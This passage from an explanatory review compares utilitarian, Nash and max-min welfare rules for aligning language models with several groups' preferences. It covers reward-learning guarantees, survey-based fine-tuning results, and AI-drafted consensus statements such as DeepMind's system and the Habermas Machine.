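Mukherjee and colleagues also trained max-min policies on the true rewards, which scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Since these policies follow the same rule, the shortfall in the table comes mainly from learning the rewards. Sharing traits recovers part of the shortfall on reviews at every minority size. On maths, it helps when the minority is 10% or less but hurts at 15% and 20%, possibly because the groups' main preferences conflict, so sharing distorts the minority's reward model once the minority has enough data of its own. But max-min also did better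 with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that some of these differences are due to variation between training runs.

### Planning for the worst plausible rewards

Zhong and colleagues also let groups share features, and they prove guarantees for all three welfare rules. They assume that developers know which group, or "party", made each comparison. Party m's preference vector over the d features of an answer is θₘ = Uαₘ, where all parties have the same U and αₘ contains only r numbers, with r much smaller than d. Their method has four steps:

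1. Fit U and every party's αₘ together.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimated θₘ, containing the values that remain plausible given the data.
3. For each candidate policy, calculate social welfare under the least favourable rewards in those sets.
4. Choose the policy whose worst plausible welfare is highest.

This caution prevents the method from choosing a policy whose answers look good only because few comparisons tested anything like them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

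C* × √[(r² + d r² log(d) / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here M is the number of parties and n is the number of comparisons from each, or from the party with the fewest if they differ. C* is large when the comparisons poorly cover the answers the best policy would give. The term with d comes from learning U and falls as more parties contribute. The r² term comes from learning one party's weights, and other parties' data cannot reduce it. A party with very few comparisons therefore still weakens the guarantee.

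The bound has the same form for the utilitarian, Nash and max-min rules. If the confidence sets contain the true rewards, a policy's worst plausible welfare cannot exceed its true welfare. Since the method picks the policy with the highest worst plausible welfare, its loss is at most the gap between the best policy's true welfare and its worst plausible welfare. If the cautious estimate of every party's utility is too low by at most ε, the average and the minimum are also too low by at most ε. The geometric mean used by the Nash rule can magnify the error, but the constant C₀ keeps utilities away from zero, which limits the magnification. For example, lowering both utilities by 0.1 reduces the geometric mean of (10, 1) by 0.18 and that of (10, 0.2) by 0.42. All three rules improve at the same rate as data accumulate, but the Nash rule can need much more data to reach a given accuracy when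 some party's utility is close to zero.

For the Nash rule, Zhong and colleagues also prove approximate Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other policy can raise one party's utility by a fraction τ or more while leaving every party at least as well off. The bound on τ is M times the bound on the welfare loss, where M is the number of parties, because a small fractional gain for one party raises the geometric mean by only about 1/M of that fraction. With 24 parties, a policy within about 1% of the best Nash welfare could still miss a 27% gain for one party that would leave no other party worse off. The guarantee compares only policies that give one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas language models usually randomise.

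Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 parties in three clusters of eight, with three prompts and nine possible answers. Each cluster had a favourite answer, and one compromise answer gave everyone a modest reward. Half the parties supplied between 150 and 3,000 comparisons each, and the other half twice as many. The researchers then searched all 729 ways of choosing one answer per prompt.

Fitting the parties' rewards jointly came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting them separately at every sample size. With the least data, the error in the estimated rewards was 0.399 for joint fitting and 0.622 for separate fitting. With the most data, the errors were 0.119 and 0.225. Pooling everyone's comparisons left a large welfare loss at every sample size, even when each party had equal weight.

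Zhong and colleagues trained only for the Nash rule, so their simulation doesn't compare the three rules. But we can use the rewards they specify to work out what each rule would choose with perfect information. The table gives each cluster's average reward before adding C₀ = 8.5.

| Rule | Whose favourite on prompts 1, 2 and 3 | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
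| Utilitarian | 1, 1, 1 | 3.33 | −0.42 | −0.58 | 0.78 |
| Nash | 1, 2, 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Max-min | 2, 1, 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Switching from the utilitarian policy to the Nash policy lowers average reward by only 0.06 and raises the worst-off cluster's reward by 1.17. Switching from Nash to max-min raises that cluster's reward only slightly more. Always giving the compromise answer would yield rewards of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50 for the three clusters, and none of them does worse than that under the turn-taking Nash policy. These numbers reflect the artificial rewards, and the utilitarian rule could look much better with a different population.

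### Comparing rules on survey questions

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares ways of combining rewards by training language models. The setting is federated, so each group keeps its preference data private, scores the shared model's answers itself and returns only the scores. The groups are countries in a worldwide survey and demographic groups in an American one. For each question, the model either predicts what share of people choose each option or ranks the options. A group's reward, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the model's answer matches that group's opinions, as predicted by a separate model trained on the surveys. All groups' rewards therefore have the same scale and zero, which makes it more reasonable to ask which group is worst off.

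Srewa and colleagues trained with the average reward, with the minimum reward and with their own adaptive method, APPA. APPA keeps a running average of each group's past rewards and gives more weight to groups with lower averages. If one group's running average is 0.1 lower than another's, its weight is about 2.7 times as large. A version of the log-sum-exp formula then combines the weighted rewards. Because the weights add up to one, each is small when there are many groups, and the formula is close to a weighted average. This makes APPA similar to a utilitarian rule whose weights shift during training. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, APPA uses the plain average.

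Each cell below gives the average score across groups, followed by the worst group's score, on test questions. The "Before" column gives the scores of the supervised fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

| Survey and task | Model | Before | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, shares | Gemma-2-2B | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
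| World, shares | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| World, shares | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| US, shares | Gemma-2-2B | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| US, shares | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| World, ranking | Gemma-2-2B | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
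| World, ranking | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| World, ranking | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US, ranking | Gemma-2-2B | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US, ranking | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US, ranking | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

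APPA usually scores best. Its largest gain over averaging for the worst group is 28%, from 0.359 to 0.461 in Gemma's ranking of the world survey. But Gemma's worst-group score there was already 0.434 before fine-tuning, so much of that gain reverses a drop caused by earlier training. On the American shares task with Qwen3-0.6B, the minimum rule beat APPA on average score, 0.823 to 0.780. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size. They report a single score for each configuration and don't estimate how much scores vary between training runs.

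The minimum rule is meant to raise the worst group's score, but in three rows it left that group lower than averaging did. Two of those differences are tiny. When Llama ranked options for the world survey, minimum training left the worst group at 0.431, below its starting score of 0.450 and well below APPA's 0.487. A max-min rule applied to those scores would choose APPA's model, so this result counts against the training method but gives no reason to reject concern for the worst-off.

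Training on the minimum may have had trouble because each update uses only one group's reward, so the model learns nothing from the others. The minimum also seems to be taken separately for each answer, whereas the final score averages each group's rewards over all questions before finding the worst group. These two calculations can favour different policies, as the earlier example of groups taking turns showed. Training on the average also had trouble. On the world shares task, it slightly lowered Qwen's average score, to 0.726, while training on the minimum raised that score to 0.810.

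In Llama's ranking of the American survey, the minimum rule raised the worst group's score from 0.270 under averaging to 0.294, but lowered the average score from 0.475 to 0.434. This loss looks more like an effect of the rule itself. But APPA reached an average of 0.499 with a worst-group score of 0.285, so much of the loss may have been avoidable.

Survey questions would allow a cleaner comparison because most have only a few options. Researchers could calculate the best set of predicted shares under each rule and measure how far each trained model falls short of it.

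## Writing consensus statements with a welfare rule

A developer can also apply a welfare rule without training it into a model. Suppose several people write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits, and a model drafts candidate statements for the whole group. The developer can use a welfare rule to choose one. The same people can then rate the chosen statement, so the developer can test the rule with human ratings instead of simulated annotators.

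### Choosing among sixteen drafts

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, which researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in groups of four or five. Participants wrote short opinions on political questions, then rated statements for agreement and quality on separate seven-point scales.

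The system works in three steps:

1. A version of Chinchilla, fine-tuned on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, reads all the opinions and drafts 16 statements.
2. A reward model reads one person's opinion and one draft, and scores how much that person would agree. It repeats this for every person and every draft.
3. A welfare function combines each draft's scores, and the group sees the draft with the highest result.

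Switching rules changes only the third step. For their main tests, Bakker and colleagues used the average, which is the utilitarian rule.

Groups gave these statements a higher average rating than statements from a prompted Chinchilla without fine-tuning in about 80% of comparisons, excluding ties. Against a single unselected draft from the fine-tuned model, the win rate was only about 60%. Participants also rated the other group members' opinions, and 65% of the time they rated their favourite statement from the system above their favourite of these opinions, though the people who wrote the opinions weren't looking for common ground.

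In about half the rounds, group members started on different sides of the question. In 40.8% of these divisive rounds, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The fine-tuned model without selection did so in 31.9% and the plainly prompted model in 33.8%, so most of this unanimous agreement did not require a welfare rule.

A system could score well by writing bland statements that anyone would accept. To test for this, Bakker and colleagues silently left out one or two opinions when generating some of the statements. Quality ratings hardly differed, but the people left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the people included, so the statements did depend on who had contributed.

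### Three rules, no reliable difference

Bakker and colleagues then used each of the three rules to choose statements and asked groups to rate them. If the rules worked as intended, the max-min statements would have had the highest minimum ratings and the utilitarian ones the highest averages. But neither the average nor the minimum rating differed reliably between rules, except that the utilitarian statements had higher minimum ratings than the max-min statements, the opposite of the intended effect.

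Bakker and colleagues suspect that choosing by the average already helps the strongest dissenter, so the rules produce similar results. In one example that illustrates this, three participants opposed a ban on smoking in the home and one, listed third, supported it. The table shows their ratings as numbers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

| Statement | Ratings | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
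|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places, not at home | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 3 |
| Ban it at home if children are present | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Ban it at home | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2 |

The first statement wins under every rule, even though the supporter of a ban much prefers the last one. Such agreement may be common. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, generated random problems with three groups and three options, and the sum and the product were highest for different options in only 17% of the problems. The rules could disagree more often over sixteen drafts, but drafts based on the same opinions probably vary less than random numbers.

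Other explanations are plausible, though the experiment did not test them. If everyone likes clear, sensible writing, a well-written draft gains on all three measures. The ratings were also noisy enough that Bakker and colleagues had people rate every statement twice and excluded people whose ratings were too inconsistent. Noise especially affects a minimum taken over four or five people, because one careless answer can change it. Selecting among 16 drafts beat not selecting only about 60% of the time, so any gap between two ways of selecting is likely to be smaller and would take many more groups to detect.

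The participants may also have been too alike. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), simulated juries whose members all came from the same century chose the same answer under every voting rule in seven of nine cases.

The reward model learned only from comparisons between statements rated by the same person, which don't determine the zero point of each person's scores. The max-min rule may therefore have protected someone who was not the worst off, which would help explain why it did worse on its own measure. But a single network scored everybody, which may have kept the zero points roughly comparable.

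DeepMind's next system, the Habermas Machine, avoids the problem by using only the order of each person's predicted scores. It chooses among the drafts in a simulated election using the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time and picks a winner based on the strength of the majorities. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that welfare functions rely on a questionable comparison of how strongly different people feel, and may reward people who exaggerate. In the original experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than human mediators' statements, and the simulated election contributed more to this than any other part of the system.

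The choice of election rule may matter less than having an election. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents write and rank statements for their users. The researchers replaced the Schulze method with a Bradley–Terry fit to the same rankings, which amounts to a Borda count when every agent ranks every statement. Two AI judges compared each winning statement with a baseline statement on how well it represented the users. The winners' success rate against the baseline fell from 62% to 57% with one judge and from 93% to 88% with the other. But there were only ten deliberations, and the gap between the judges was much larger than the gap between the rules. For statements from a prompt that asked for specifics, the win rate was 26% with one judge and 87% with the other.

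### A lottery over statements

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply welfare rules while a language model writes the text. They treat the possible texts as a tree in which each branch adds one of a few likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), and each path from the root to a tip is a complete statement.

They represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. The person's utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write it, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Probabilities are positive, as the Nash rule requires. If p is a lottery that gives each statement X a probability p(X), person i's expected utility is

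Uᵢ(p) = sum over X of p(X) × Pᵢ(X),

where Pᵢ(X) is the probability of X under person i's model. The Nash-optimal lottery maximises

log U₁(p) + … + log Uₙ(p).

This is a convex program, so any local optimum is also the best overall, and standard methods can solve it if the tree is small enough to list. The system then writes a statement by sampling one token at a time. The chance of each token is the lottery's total probability on statements that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by its total probability on all statements that begin with the text so far.

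The Nash-optimal lottery belongs to the ex-ante core. A lottery p is in the core if no coalition could do better with its proportional share of the probability. More exactly, there must be no coalition S and lottery q for which

(|S| / n) × Uᵢ(q) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for everyone in S,

with at least one member strictly better off. "Ex ante" means that the comparison uses expected utilities, before anyone knows which statement the lottery will draw.

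The proof is short. If p is Nash-optimal, moving a little probability towards any other lottery q cannot increase the sum of logarithms. This implies

U₁(q)/U₁(p) + … + Uₙ(q)/Uₙ(p) ≤ n.

If a coalition S could block p with q, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be higher. The coalition's ratios alone would then sum to more than n, which is impossible.

The utilitarian rule has no such protection. Suppose statement A is worth 0.9 to one person and nothing to two others, while B is worth 0.4 to each of the others and nothing to the first. The utilitarian rule chooses A because its total is higher, 0.9 against 0.8. If the other two could put their two-thirds share of the probability on B, they would each get an expected 0.27 instead of nothing. The Nash lottery gives them that much, because it draws A one-third of the time and B two-thirds.

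Blair and Larson confirmed the pattern on a tree of 81 statements with simulated people. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, while the utilitarian choice became easier to block as people's preferences became more concentrated.

Statement probabilities may not be sensible utilities. If a person's model gives each token a probability of one-third, a 25-token statement has a probability of about 10⁻¹² and a 50-token statement about 10⁻²⁴. The shorter statement has about a trillion times the utility, although few people value brevity that much. A lottery over statements of different lengths could therefore strongly favour short ones.

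The tree also grows very quickly. With only two options per token, there are about 10¹⁵ possible 50-token statements. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of tokens instead. With two options for each ten-token block, only 32 statements remain, and the core guarantee applies only to those. Blair and Larson prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because the discarded statements may include one that everybody likes.

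### Searching for the best worst case

A group that wants a consensus statement usually wants a single text rather than a random draw from several. To find one, Blair and Larson use the max-min rule, searching for the statement whose lowest log-probability under any person's model is highest. They try two ways of searching the tree. Beam search extends the four best partial statements at each step and discards the rest. Lookahead examines every continuation up to a few tokens ahead, adds the first token of the best one and repeats.

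The measure of success is perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 3 means that the text is about as predictable under a participant's model as a series of choices among three equally likely tokens. The worst-case perplexity is the highest among the participants, and lower is better.

The main test used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, and Llama 3.1 8B both wrote and scored the statements. An additional test used five questions, and Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements. In that test, GPT-4.1 also ranked six methods' statements on each person's behalf. The last column gives the worst rank a method's statement received for any person, averaged over questions and runs.

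| Method | Main test, Llama perplexity | Additional test, Gemma perplexity | Additional test, Llama perplexity | Additional test, worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 drafts (5 in the additional test) | 6.35 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 drafts | not tested | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

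Beam search led by a large margin in the main test, but that test favours it because the search optimises the same quantity that the test measures. In the additional test, beam search beat the best of five drafts when Gemma scored its own text, but lost when Llama scored it. The best of 50 drafts beat beam search on all three measures. Drafting whole statements and then choosing one, as Bakker and colleagues did, therefore seems to work at least as well as beam search if there are enough drafts.

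A statement can also have low perplexity when people disagree with it. Five participants were asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy. Two said yes, and another thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. One beam-search statement nevertheless began, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". On this question, beam search averaged a worst-case perplexity of 3.22, against 8.57 for the best of four drafts. A plain, fluent sentence can be quite predictable under a model even when it contradicts the opinion in the prompt.

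Blair and Larson compared their utilities with ratings from 42 people, who each rated five statements about abortion. The correlation rose when the model was given more of a person's opinion, but they describe it as "still somewhat low" even with the full text. They did not ask people to rate the statements their methods produced. They also did not search for utilitarian or Nash statements to compare with the max-min ones, so their results are evidence about search methods, not about which rule to use.

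### Human judgments of the rules

Bakker and colleagues' experiment still appears to be the only one in which people rated consensus statements chosen under all three rules. In the closest recent comparison, *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) asked 284 people to judge restaurant recommendations for fictional groups of five on a scale from −3 to 3. Recommendations chosen by the sum of the members' ratings scored 0.51 for fairness and 0.76 for whether the group would agree with the choice, while those chosen by the max-min rule scored 0.48 and 0.68.

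With about 40 participants per rule, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The make-up of the group had a much larger effect, and each rule did better or worse depending on whether the group had one dissenter, two camps or no pattern. The study did not include the Nash rule. Its participants were also guessing how other people would feel, and they judged each rule's fourth choice because, in the scenario, the groups had already visited the top three.

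How a model drafts a compromise can strongly affect whether people prefer it. In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026), people ranked compromises written with different prompts. Two methods that combined step-by-step reasoning with feedback received 37% and 40% of first choices, while a single prompt received 5%.

People clearly prefer the Nash rule when they can see everyone's utilities. Moore and colleagues showed American participants three proposals for improving health care, with the exact benefit to each of three equal groups, and asked for the "best compromise". In one problem, the proposals were worth (51, 1, 1), (1, 101, 101) and (51, 51, 51). The second has the largest sum, which makes it the utilitarian choice, and the third has the largest product, which makes it the Nash choice. Across problems where these two rules disagreed, 54% of answers matched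 the Nash choice and 17% the utilitarian one. When participants were given charts, the Nash share rose to between 67% and 76%, even when the chart represented the sum. Participants also preferred the Nash choice where it differed from the max-min choice.

These problems are much easier than writing for a real group, since the benefits are known and share a unit and a zero point. Moore and colleagues also selected problems on which the rules disagreed. A similar test for consensus statements would have people rate a large, varied set of drafts, then compare the drafts that each rule selects from those ratings. That would remove the reward model's errors and show how often the rules disagree about real text.
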